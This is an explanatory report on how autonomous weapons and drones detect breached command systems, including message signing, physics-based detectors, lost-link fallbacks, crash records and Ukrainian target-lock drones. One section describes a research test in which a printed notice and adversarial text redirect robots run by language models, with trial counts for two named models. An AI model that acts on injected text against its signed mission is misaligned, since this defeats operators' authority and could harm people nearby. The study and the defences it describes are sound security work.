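# What an autonomous weapon should do when its command system is breached, and the danger of exploring by default

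## What does it mean for a weapon's command system to be breached?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. It still follows human instructions, because people load a mission before launch and may send changes while the weapon is under way. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do if those instructions are corrupted or an unauthorized person starts sending them, because by then nobody may be able to tell it what to do.

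An armed drone is forty minutes into a flight when its software routinely compares the mission in working memory with a signed copy. The planners gave that copy a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which stops matching if anyone changes the file. The two missions differ. The boundary of the permitted area has moved several kilometres, and the list of target types has one more entry. The engine, cameras and radio all work.

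Reloading the signed copy is the right response if a memory fault caused the mismatch. But the operator may have changed the mission in flight for a good reason, such as friendly troops having moved, and then the signed copy is out of date. Or an intruder who could write to the mission file might also have been able to change the program that checks it, in which case even a passed check would be little evidence that the file is intact. The drone's software can tell only that the two files differ, and the possible explanations call for different actions.

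The case is invented, but the weakness it describes is common. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard cites a 2014 review by Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who found significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack in nearly all the US weapon systems tested. Vignard doubts that any weapon can ever be completely invulnerable. The same software flaw may also affect every weapon of a class, and in an autonomous weapon it might go unnoticed for longer because the operators are further away in space and time.

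### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, as long as they can attack without further input from that person. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot, and steer the missile, provided the operator decides which targets to attack. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank, so a weapon sent to attack any tanks of a given model that it encounters counts as autonomous.

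With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the specific target, so a breach has to corrupt the record of that choice to redirect the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, a person describes a kind of target and software chooses what to attack, so the stored description is all that remains on board of that person's judgement. If a breach changes the description, the weapon will still work properly but will attack something else. The Department of Defense calls this an "unintended engagement". The term covers an attack on people or things that the weapon's commanders or operators did not mean to hit, and also collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

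The definitions may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed by the end of September, and there was no sign of a reissued text by early October, so the 2023 wording is the best available.

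### What can go wrong, and where

A weapon receives its orders and limits through its command system, which consists of the people, the radio or satellite links, the cryptographic keys that prove where a message came from, the software at both ends, and the data stored on board.

The most useful vocabulary for the people comes from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), an advisory document for engineers and managers who build unmanned systems for air, land and sea. It updates a 2007 guide and contains 36 short rules, or "precepts", on how to manage, operate and design such systems. A programme may depart from a precept, but it should record its engineering reasons and have the appropriate authority accept the risk.

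The guide separates the *command entity*, always a human with the authority to direct the system, from the *control entity*, the human (an "operator") or software currently authorised to do so. Software can therefore legitimately be in charge. The command entity can withdraw or transfer that authorisation at any time, so authority can change hands several times in one flight. To confirm that a controller is valid, a weapon needs evidence that the controller holds authority now, which a key issued before take-off does not prove by itself.

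The stored data include the command parameters, the values that set out what the weapon may do:

- the mission, typically a route made up of waypoints and a task to perform;
- the area in which the weapon may operate and attack;
- the time limit (under the US directive a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator);
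- the target types;
- the engagement rules, which set the conditions for firing;
- the fallback plan, for use when the normal source of orders fails.

Together, these values determine the weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input.

A machine's parameters can go wrong without an attack. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an incident with a drone whose ground station sends the number of waypoints before sending the waypoints themselves. The software let the user enter more waypoints than that number, and the failed uploads stayed in a buffer. When the pilot sent a second mission, the drone followed it for a while, then abruptly began flying something like the first mission, using waypoints the pilot assumed were gone. Those waypoints had all come from the genuine pilot but were out of date. The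 paper adds that an attacker might exploit the same flaw by storing up old orders and triggering them later.

A breach, then, is an event after which nobody can rely on the weapon's orders, parameters or controller. The word is a good deal narrower than "failure" in the US directive, which takes in human error, coding mistakes, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations along with cyberattack. It also leaves out two troubles that may look much the same to a worried operator on the ground. One is a lost link, where contact with the controller has gone but the stored orders are intact. The other is spoofed navigation. (Jamming blocks a signal; spoofing replaces it with a false one.)

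| Condition | What has happened | What still holds | What is now in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Jamming, distance or a fault has cut contact with the controller | Stored orders, fallback plan, position | Whether the orders are still current, and whether anyone can call off an attack |
| Spoofed navigation | False signals have given the weapon a wrong position | Stored orders, identity of the controller | Position, and with it every limit that depends on position, including the route home |
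| Corrupted parameters | Stored values differ from the ones the operators approved | Sensors, position, possibly the link | Any of the parameters, including the fallback plan |
| Hostile or false controller | Someone without valid authority is directing the weapon | Sensors and position; stored orders only if the intruder could not rewrite them | Every incoming message, including orders to stop and reports that all is well |

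These conditions can occur together, and an attacker has reason to combine them. Jamming the link could trigger the weapon's return home, and spoofing its navigation could then send it to a location the attacker chose.

### Why corruption and takeover are harder

Planners can prepare for a lost link when nothing else has gone wrong. The survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes the standard response, in which a drone that cannot regain contact with its ground station follows a predetermined protocol, such as returning to base or destroying itself to avoid capture. A human chose that protocol beforehand, and the record of the choice is reliable.

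Spoofed navigation is worse, because even an intact geographic boundary won't reliably contain an aircraft whose computed position is five kilometres off. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in machines that combine software with physical parts, notes that false GPS signals cause drones to drift or land in unauthorised places. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a recovery method that checks for a mismatch between the drone's control actions and its GPS readings. When it detects one, it replaces the suspect readings with "virtual sensors", which are predictions from a physical model of the aircraft. In the paper's example, the drone returns to a safe altitude.

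By contrast, only another copy of the target list, or a person who remembers what it was supposed to contain, can show that an entry is wrong. The laws of motion can't reveal the error, because the drone will fly just as smoothly towards a target that nobody approved.

The fallback plan for when a mission fails is often part of the mission data. According to the Department of Defense guide, the safe state that a machine tries to reach after a serious failure can come from its design, from mission parameters that the operator entered, or from both. The guide gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that loses its command link and, with no return points programmed, would keep flying out of range. The recovery method for spoofed drones also depends on data entered in advance, since mission planners must choose the safe destinations before the flight.

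An intruder who can alter a weapon's target list can perhaps also alter the coordinates stored for its base. "Return to base" will then send an armed aircraft wherever those coordinates point. Changing the timer that triggers the lost-link procedure could stop the procedure from ever starting. A hostile controller may not need to change any stored settings, because the procedure won't start while the controller keeps sending messages.

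Designers have partial remedies. The guide advises them to keep safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before use, which helps more against a random fault than against someone who can write to all of them. A designer could also put the fallback in permanent memory, where no mission upload can change it. But the fallback would then have to be the same for every mission, and the people who set it at the factory cannot know where the front line, the nearest village or the friendly airfield will be.

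### States, modes and what "safe" means

Most advice to designers about failing machines is to send them to a safe state. The Department of Defense guide defines a *state* as a condition in which a system or subsystem can exist, and each can be in only one state at a time. A *mode* describes the system from the user's side, such as transit, training, maintenance or execution. Each combination of modes corresponds to a set of states, which may be all safe, all unsafe or a mixture.

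A *safe state* is one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk for its operational mode and environment. In the guide's example, "weapons armed" is not a safe state during logistics and pre-deployment, but it is safe ("except to the enemy") when the system is engaging a target. The guide's glossary defines the term more strictly, as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities.

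To apply the relative definition, software needs to establish what mode the weapon is in and what surrounds it, but the mode comes from orders, which are in doubt after a breach. The strict definition has the advantage of not depending on the mission, but an armed aircraft in flight can hardly satisfy it, since even a disarmed aircraft has to come down somewhere. In practice, a designer will probably aim for something more modest than either definition and look for the least harmful condition that the weapon can reach without relying on the suspect data.

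In one of the guide's examples, an unmanned aircraft has instructions to return to base if it loses its link. The link drops just after the aircraft, with its weapons energised, receives a command to fire. According to the guide, if contact resumes, the aircraft and weapons should default to the planned or expected state. That rule is reasonable for a lost link, but much less useful after parameters have been corrupted, because the record of what was planned is missing.

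A preset safe state can also be poorly chosen. The guide mentions an unmanned boat that switched to its preset safe state after its steering cable snapped, then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

### Exploration

Exploratory behaviour is movement or action that software chooses in order to learn about the surroundings, without an assigned destination or target. For example, a drone whose mission file fails a check is exploring if it widens its circles to look for landmarks, but not if it flies a stored route home.

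Little has been written directly on whether an armed machine should ever explore freely after a breach. Vignard observed in 2017 that few experts had considered the risks of unintended interactions between cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and that diplomats discussed the two subjects in separate forums with almost no overlap in participants. Engineers have since published a good deal on how drones can survive attacks, but the recovery work described above is about keeping the aircraft safe and includes little on what an armed drone may do with its weapons while it recovers. The 2021 guide has glossary entries for "fail safe" and "learning mode" but none for exploration. There also seems to be no public record of a fielded weapon that explores freely once its command system has been breached. The direct evidence is therefore mainly policy texts and safety guidance on failure and interference.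 The rest comes by analogy from lost-link procedures, munitions that search for targets, unarmed robots that explore, and drones that recover from cyberattack.

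## How can a machine tell that its orders have been corrupted?

The drone's software detected one sign of a breach by comparing its two conflicting mission files. Software can also check each message as it arrives, check whether a command suits what the machine is doing, and check whether sensor readings are physically plausible and consistent with one another. Most published detail concerns open-source software for small drones and robots run by language models, so it applies to weapons only by analogy.

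### Checking each message

Many small drones and their ground stations communicate through a protocol called MAVLink. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains how a drone can check that a command comes from a trusted source. The ground station and the drone store the same 32-byte secret key. The sender runs the key, the message and a timestamp through a hash function, which produces a code that changes if any of them changes. The sender then attaches the first 48 bits of the code to the message. The drone repeats the calculation with its own key and discards the message if the 48 bits don't match. A random guess would have about one chance in 280 trillion of matching.

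The code alone wouldn't stop someone from recording a genuine order and sending it again later, so the timestamp must rise with every message on a link. The drone rejects a message if its timestamp is no later than that of the last message on the same link, or is more than one minute behind the drone's own clock.

These protections work only if someone turns them on. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has signing off by default. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot accepts every message if nobody has loaded a key, whatever the setting. It always accepts three types of message unsigned, including collision warnings, because some of the equipment that sends them may not support signing. Its protection against recordings of old messages can also weaken after a restart, because most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, before the software can save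 the latest timestamp.

In March 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed the lack of default authentication as a flaw. Its entry, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), warns that without message signing, anyone with access to the link can send any message, including one that gives direct access to the drone's command line. The government team that reported the flaw rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

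Some older evidence concerns weapons directly. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers using fairly simple tools took control of weapon systems under development and operated largely undetected. The causes included poor password management and unencrypted communications.

A message check catches forged, altered and replayed orders. It can't recover an order that jamming has blocked, and it can't distinguish the operator from a thief who has the key. With MAVLink, the drone holds the same key as the ground station, and PX4 stores it on a memory card, so anyone who captures the drone can read it. A public-key signature avoids this problem because the drone checks messages with a public key, which can't be used to sign them.

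### Checking what is already in memory

A fault or an intruder could still change the stored values after the drone has accepted a message. The drone's software can detect the change by comparing the stored mission with a signed copy, as it did in the opening example. This check works as well for a target list as for a route, because it doesn't depend on the new value looking suspicious.

The comparison needs to cover flight settings as well as the mission. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes settings that a command can change in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, including how strongly the aircraft corrects an error in pitch and how often the main control loop runs (400 times a second by default). Changing those settings may crash a drone even if its mission file is intact. Alarm thresholds need the same check,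 since an intruder can silence an alarm by raising its threshold.

The signed copy may be out of date. An intruder could also restore last week's mission, which would pass the check because its signature is genuine too. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses both problems by giving each mission update a new version number and a fresh signature, and marking the previous version as superseded. The robot then has to keep a record of which missions are no longer valid. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that if a crash restores an earlier copy of that record, an old mission could become valid again.

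Keeping redundant copies of the orders is a simpler check, but it helps mainly against random faults. With three copies, software can reject one that differs from the other two. Neither method detects a mission that was wrong when the planners signed it.

### Refusing commands that don't fit the moment

A command can be authentic and within its permitted range and still destroy the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* gives the example of a command to open a drone's parachute. According to ArduPilot's documentation, the parachute should open only if the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not in either of two acrobatic flight modes. The software did not enforce these conditions, and researchers opened the parachute during a climb.

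Combinations of settings can be dangerous too. PX4 limits the drone's pitch rate to 220 degrees per second by default, and operators can raise the limit to 1,800. But when two related settings were high, a limit of 221 caused a crash. Checking each setting separately would not have caught the problem.

The paper's solution is a checker that examines every command before it reaches the flight software. It checks that the parachute command meets its conditions, that a new pitch limit satisfies a formula involving three related settings, and that the number of waypoints matches the number announced. The design assumes an attacker who controls the ground station, can send properly authenticated commands, and has taken over some of the drone's software, but not the flight control software.

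The researchers sent simulated ArduPilot and PX4 drones the messages used in three types of attack, and the checker detected all three. In a separate test on a 25-waypoint mission, the full design raised average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds on PX4. The researchers consider these delays acceptable for normal flying.

Three out of three is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the rules with those three attacks in mind. They report no false-alarm rate, but they do describe a legitimate command the checker would refuse. A skilled pilot might deliberately break the parachute rules to slow down and avoid a head-on crash.

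Some autopilots already have rules of this kind. PX4, for example, blocks changes to its signing key while the vehicle is armed, which for a drone means that the motors are live. A weapon could similarly be programmed not to fire outside its permitted area, or not to accept a new target type in mid-flight without a second person's approval. But such rules catch only what their writers anticipated. If an intruder swaps one permitted target type for another when the rules allow changes, the weapon will accept the command.

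### Checking against physics and other sensors

An autopilot can predict its next sensor readings from its recent motion, then compare them with the actual readings. ArduPilot does this with a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method. The drone switches to landing if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, according to *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024).

This works well if a false GPS signal suddenly moves the drone's apparent position by a hundred metres, but badly if the position drifts by a few centimetres at a time. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that such detectors raise no alarm during a slow drift until the accumulated error is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its own state.

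One remedy is to add up small errors over time, with a method called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). In a simple version, the software keeps a running total:

*new total = max(0, old total + size of latest error − allowance for normal noise)*

The detector adds up the part of each error that exceeds an allowance, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A drift that stays below the allowance never adds to the total. A smaller allowance could catch smaller drifts, but an ordinary gust of wind could then set off the alarm. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* says that a detector can mistake sudden wind changes for GPS spoofing, and microwave signals or overlapping Wi-Fi channels for jamming.

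The same trade-off affects detectors that use rules about behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a system by Mitchell and Chen that turns rules for a drone's sensors and moving parts into a list of safe and unsafe states. In testing, they adjusted it to balance catching attacks against raising false alarms.

### When the signature is valid but the order is wrong

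A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved a message, but that person may have been deceived, or an intruder may be using the operator's own ground station. When a robot uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to turn a request into a plan, the model also takes in text from the surroundings and can mistake it for an order, even if the original order is intact.

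In Chepuri and Srivastava's example, an operator signs a mission for a hospital robot to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model changes the destination. The new route is safe and the signature is still valid, but nobody with authority approved the change.

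The AuthGuard-R design assumes that the attacker controls the language model completely. The attacker can feed it text, speech and documents, knows how the checks work, and can adapt after each refusal. But the design also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the operator's signing key and can't alter the checking software, the clock, the record of past missions, the software that estimates the robot's position, or the low-level controller. For a weapon, these are large exceptions, since a breach could affect any of them. If the position software places the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the checks may approve an action in the wrong room.

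The robot takes an action only if it passes two checks. An authorisation gate compares the action with the signed mission, including the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and regions, the numerical limits and the expiry time. This gate also tracks where each value came from, so that text from a camera can describe a corridor but can't change the destination. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe.

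The researchers first built eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. The safety gate alone let all eleven unauthorised actions through. The two gates together blocked all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate ones. The researchers then tried to mislead two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-source Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 trials. Some attacks used fixed text, and in others a second copy of the model rewrote the text after seeing the target's reply.

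| Language model | Attack text | Trials in which the model followed the attack | Resulting actions that the authorisation gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten after each reply | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten after each reply | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, as a program that compares each destination with a signed list should. The models' behaviour varied a great deal, which is a good reason not to rely on a model to check whether its own actions are authorised.

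In an early run, the language model proposed returning to base, and the gate approved because the signed mission allowed it. The mission was supposed to allow a return only when the battery was low, but that condition had been left out. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. An armed drone's fallback plan contains conditions of this kind, and the gate can enforce only those that someone has written down.

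Seven legitimate actions are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate action in three would still allow all seven about 6% of the time. Chepuri and Srivastava describe their results as preliminary and have not yet tested the design in a full robot simulator.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 mission hours contains a breach, and that a detector catches 95% of breaches but also raises a false alarm in 1% of clean hours.

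Over 100,000 mission hours, 100 hours contain a breach and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 hours are clean, and 1% of them, or 999, produce a false alarm. That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real:

*95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%*

Catching every breach would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of clean hours would raise it to about half. The share would also rise to about half if false alarms stayed at their current rate but breaches occurred in one hour in 100, which might be realistic near an enemy with strong cyber and electronic warfare units. A designer could also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm, but that helps less if the same gust of wind sets off both.

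People tend to stop paying attention to frequent alarms. GAO auditors quoted by WRAL said that one intrusion detection system correctly identified the testers' activities, but its operators had become desensitised because it was "always 'red'". Lawfare's *Summary* of the same findings describes testers who deliberately crashed a weapon system without arousing suspicion, because it often crashed on its own. Vignard worries that if operators get used to surprising behaviour from weapons that use machine learning, such behaviour will no longer alert them to a breach.

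The fallback therefore has to be tolerable when a false alarm triggers it. In the illustration, a weapon that destroyed itself at every alarm would end 999 sound missions to stop 95 compromised ones. A weapon that left its planned route at every alarm would do so about ten times without cause for each real compromise. An enemy who learned what sets off the alarm could also trigger the fallback on purpose.

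### When the detector runs on the compromised computer

These checks are all software, so an intruder may be able to change them. Someone who controls the weapon's computer could replace the signed copy along with the key that verifies it, raise an alarm threshold, or make the checker report a match every time. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* notes that an attacker with full control of a drone's operating system could bypass the checker by sending commands straight to the flight software, so its design isolates both from the drone's networking software.

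The operator on the ground may be no better able to notice. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) describes one of the GAO's cases, in which testers took control of the operators' terminals, saw what the operators were seeing in real time, and could manipulate the system. An intruder with that access could keep the display looking normal while the weapon followed different orders. If the weapon is out of contact, the operator has no display to check, and the absence of an alarm could mean either that the orders are intact or that the intruder has disabled the detector.

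## What do armed machines do now when they lose their controller?

A lost link is easier to detect than a corrupted target list because the messages stop. Armed drones have had set procedures for a lost link since at least the 2000s, and most of the evidence on how fallback modes behave comes from these drones. The procedures assume that the stored orders are still sound, which may not be true after a breach.

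The Department of Defense guide recommends that a machine revert to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact with its controller for a set period, and that the operator's display report the loss at once. The software also has to recognise expected losses of contact, such as when a route passes behind a mountain. If the period is very short, every hill and steep turn will set off the fallback, but if it is thirty seconds, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour will cover about 1.7 kilometres before it reacts.

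Under the guide's precept DSP-11, a machine should move to a safe state and mode that people configured beforehand after any failure that affects safety, including loss or corruption of its communications link. Its designers should work out how it can fail and plan a response to each failure, such as moving to a safe zone or crashing in one. The response can depend on the machine's location, damage and remaining power. The latest policy, engagement rules and operator's instructions take precedence, although a machine without a link can only know the latest ones it received.

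The aircraft with no return point and the spinning boat, both described earlier, are examples from this precept. The aircraft had no stored plan for losing its link, and the boat's plan didn't suit a snapped steering cable. For the boat, the guide suggests a remote shut-off switch, which would work only while the boat could receive a signal. In a more successful example, a ground vehicle loses its command signal and drives itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it.

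### The existing fallbacks

Most fallbacks belong to one of the types below, and a machine may use several in turn.

| Fallback | What the machine does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or stop | A vehicle or boat halts; a drone with rotors hovers | The place is safe to stop in, and power lasts |
| Land | An aircraft comes down where it is | The ground below is clear, and nobody hostile is waiting |
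| Return to a set point | The machine follows a stored route to a base or exit point | The route is correct and current, and navigation works |
| Circle and wait | An aircraft orbits until the link returns | Fuel lasts, and the airspace is safe |
| Finish the attack | The weapon continues to a target that the operator has already selected | The software keeps following the right object, and attacking it is still lawful |
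| Disarm | The software or a separate device prevents the weapon from firing | The disarming mechanism doesn't depend on the part that failed |
| Self-destruct | The machine destroys itself | The blast and debris harm nobody, and the alarm is genuine |

The Predator, an armed US drone flown from the ground over a satellite link, had a stored plan called an "emergency mission". The pilot entered the plan, and the aircraft's software should have followed it whenever the link failed, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator that disappeared on 4 September 2017. That aircraft did not return. Radar controllers and a fighter crew searched near its last position and along the emergency route without a confirmed sighting, and the investigators could not establish why the link had failed.

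Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) reported that Predator pilots constantly updated the lost-link pattern, the route home the aircraft follows if it loses contact, during a flight. A route that was clear at take-off may later cross bad weather or another aircraft's path, so if the pilot forgets to update it, the aircraft will follow an outdated plan.

Disarming doesn't determine where an aircraft goes, so a designer has to combine it with another fallback. The guide recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to stop the weapon from launching, firing or arming. It also recommends a visible way to confirm that weapons are safe when the aircraft is recovered, because it may return with unfired and possibly armed missiles.

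Self-destruction keeps a machine out of enemy hands. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported that the Blaze, a Latvian drone that intercepts other drones, destroys itself if its link breaks. The Department of Defense guide says that a self-destructing machine should alert its operator first and leave no unexploded munitions, but an operator whose link has failed won't receive the alert. The Predator and the larger Reaper had a more limited option, a remote command to erase their data. Popular Science pointed out that the command might not work when the link is dead, which is when an operator would most likely need it.

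### Target lock in Ukraine

Most of these fallbacks abort the mission, but Ukrainian drones increasingly use one that completes it. UNIAN, retelling an August 2026 report by Business Insider, describes a function called "target lock". The operator marks a target in the drone's camera view, and software then tracks it from one image to the next and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the video or command link, the drone carries on and strikes the target.

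Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal just before impact. Russian jamming can cause this, and so can the drone's own movements. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive or sharp turn can point its antenna away from the satellite. A drone programmed to return home when it loses the signal would abandon many attacks in their last few seconds.

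Unless software can take over the flying, jamming often brings a drone down before it reaches its target, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025). Some Ukrainian manufacturers and officials also want one person to manage many drones, to offset Russia's larger army, and that requires software to do more of the flying.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that Russia and Ukraine have both worked on this kind of image recognition since at least mid-2023. In 2025 the institute judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A year later, Zhluktenko described target lock as a feature of many Ukrainian drones. Manufacturers also sell it separately. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module, the TFL-1, that adds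 it to several types of drone.

Target lock preserves a human's choice of target, but nobody can cancel that choice after the link drops. If an operator marks a truck one kilometre from the drone, and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it will take 36 seconds to arrive. If the link fails at the start, the drone will continue even if the truck pulls up beside civilians or its crew gets out to surrender. The Department of Defense guide recommends an abort function for every unmanned system, and gives the example of one that is about to attack a friendly target, but a radio abort can't reach a drone that has lost its link.

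The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares what the camera sees with stored images and steers towards the best match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Another expert in the article warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could build up an error and end up threatening friendly forces or civilians. That risk is much greater than in a 36-second dive, because the drone might reach the wrong place before it starts looking for a target.

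Some reported uses go beyond target lock as Zhluktenko describes it. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in trucks and said it had hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Planners had chosen the bases and the kind of target, but it isn't clear that a person selected each aircraft.

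Sources also disagree about the Hornet. Zhluktenko says that humans remain substantially involved in all the systems now on the battlefield. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, says that the Hornet can select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI in it remains unclear. If he is right, the Hornet fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon when it flies without a link, while a drone that only follows a target marked by its operator is semi-autonomous. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes flying without a constant live link as fairly common in Ukraine, and discusses a Ukrainian defence figure's claim that ten drones in a test cut their link and then searched for targets by themselves.

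### When the fallback fails

Official records contain several cases in which a drone lost its controller and did not do what its operators expected. Most involve faults or human error, so they show how lost-link procedures work in practice but are only indirect evidence of what would happen in an attack.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a robot helicopter that can carry weapons, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew northwest into restricted airspace near Washington, and the Navy blamed a software anomaly, FlightGlobal reported. The Register (2010) said that a user's action had also contributed. Operators took about 30 minutes to restore control, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the Navy considered sending fighters to intercept the helicopter. The operators restored the link by switching to another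 ground station, then landed the helicopter safely at a nearby airfield.

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an armed Reaper during a combat mission in Afghanistan, and it flew on towards the edge of Afghan airspace. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* confirms that a piloted aircraft brought it down, but gives no technical cause for the loss of control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, citing leaked Pentagon documents reported by The New York Times, says that a missile from an F-15E destroyed the Reaper's engine as it neared Tajikistan, and that the controller then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside. The Air Force reported no civilian injuries.

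Russia had to do something similar on 5 October 2024, when one of its fighters shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth combat drone that was flying over the front line into Ukrainian-held territory. The UK Ministry of Defence thought it likely that Russia had lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it from Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's stealth drone program suffers major setback due to costly friendly fire*. RBC-Ukraine reported that pro-Russian social media channels also said the operator had lost control. Neither the ministry nor the channels explained how. Debris damaged several homes near Kostiantynivka but caused no casualties, and the ministry judged that the loss could still give Ukraine valuable intelligence.

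In both cases, the last resort was a piloted fighter. That can work for a single large aircraft flying in a steady direction, but it seems unlikely to work for dozens of small drones.

The case closest to a corrupted command system is a Predator crash on 7 January 2016, during a combat support mission in the US Central Command region. The aircraft's flight computer developed memory faults and sent several warnings. US Air Force investigators found that the aircraft automatically loaded its emergency mission after the warnings started, and that the failing software probably corrupted this mission. The computer then reset and the aircraft lost its link. Following the corrupted mission, it headed for a waypoint and altitude that nobody had chosen, and gradually descended until it hit the ground.

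The lost-link procedure started on time and followed its data, but the same memory fault had damaged both the flight software and the plan meant to rescue the aircraft. Comparing stored copies of the plan, as the guide recommends, might have caught the damage before the aircraft followed it. The fault was accidental, and the aircraft flew into the ground without attacking anything, but an intruder who could write to the same memory might deliberately set a waypoint to cause harm.

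Two other crashes happened because the aircraft was not following the plan its crew expected. On 8 March 2016, a Predator crew's control console locked up and the link to the aircraft failed. The link returned after the crew switched to a second console, but five seconds later the half that carries data from the aircraft to the ground failed. The crew concluded that both halves had failed and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. US Air Force investigators found that the aircraft was still receiving the crew's commands, including an idle throttle setting, so the emergency mission never started and the aircraft descended until it crashed.

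The second crash involved a Reaper landing at Kanoya in Japan on 22 August 2023. Close to the ground, a Reaper that loses its link has a special fallback, which applies full power, climbs away from people and buildings, and tries to regain the link. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash gives the sequence to the second:

- The Reaper touched down normally, and the pilot moved the throttle to idle.
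- Three seconds later the link failed, and the software applied full power to take off again.
- Nine seconds after that, the aircraft left the runway.
- After six more seconds the link returned. Control passed automatically to the pilot's throttle, which was still at idle.
- The aircraft lost speed and stalled. The pilot then applied full power but pulled the nose up too steeply, which made the stall worse, and it hit the runway 15 seconds after the link had returned.

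The crash destroyed a $21.5 million aircraft but injured nobody. The investigators blamed the loss of the link and the crew's failure to follow the standard procedure of matching their controls to what the aircraft was doing. The crew had noticed the aircraft taking off again but didn't realise that the lost-link software was responsible. The design also contributed. The fallback was working until the link came back, when the aircraft accepted a throttle position from before the interruption as a current command.

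### Setting off a fallback on purpose

A drone's software can't easily determine whether distance, a fault or an enemy has cut its link. Anyone with a strong enough jammer can therefore trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, and an enemy who knows the procedure can roughly predict what the drone will do next.

Iran may have exploited this in 2011, although nobody has proved it. That December it displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed US stealth drone, with little visible damage. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then supplied false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran at what its computer registered as its home base in Afghanistan. If the account is true, the specialists never needed to break the encryption on the drone's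 commands, because its fallback was to fly home without them.

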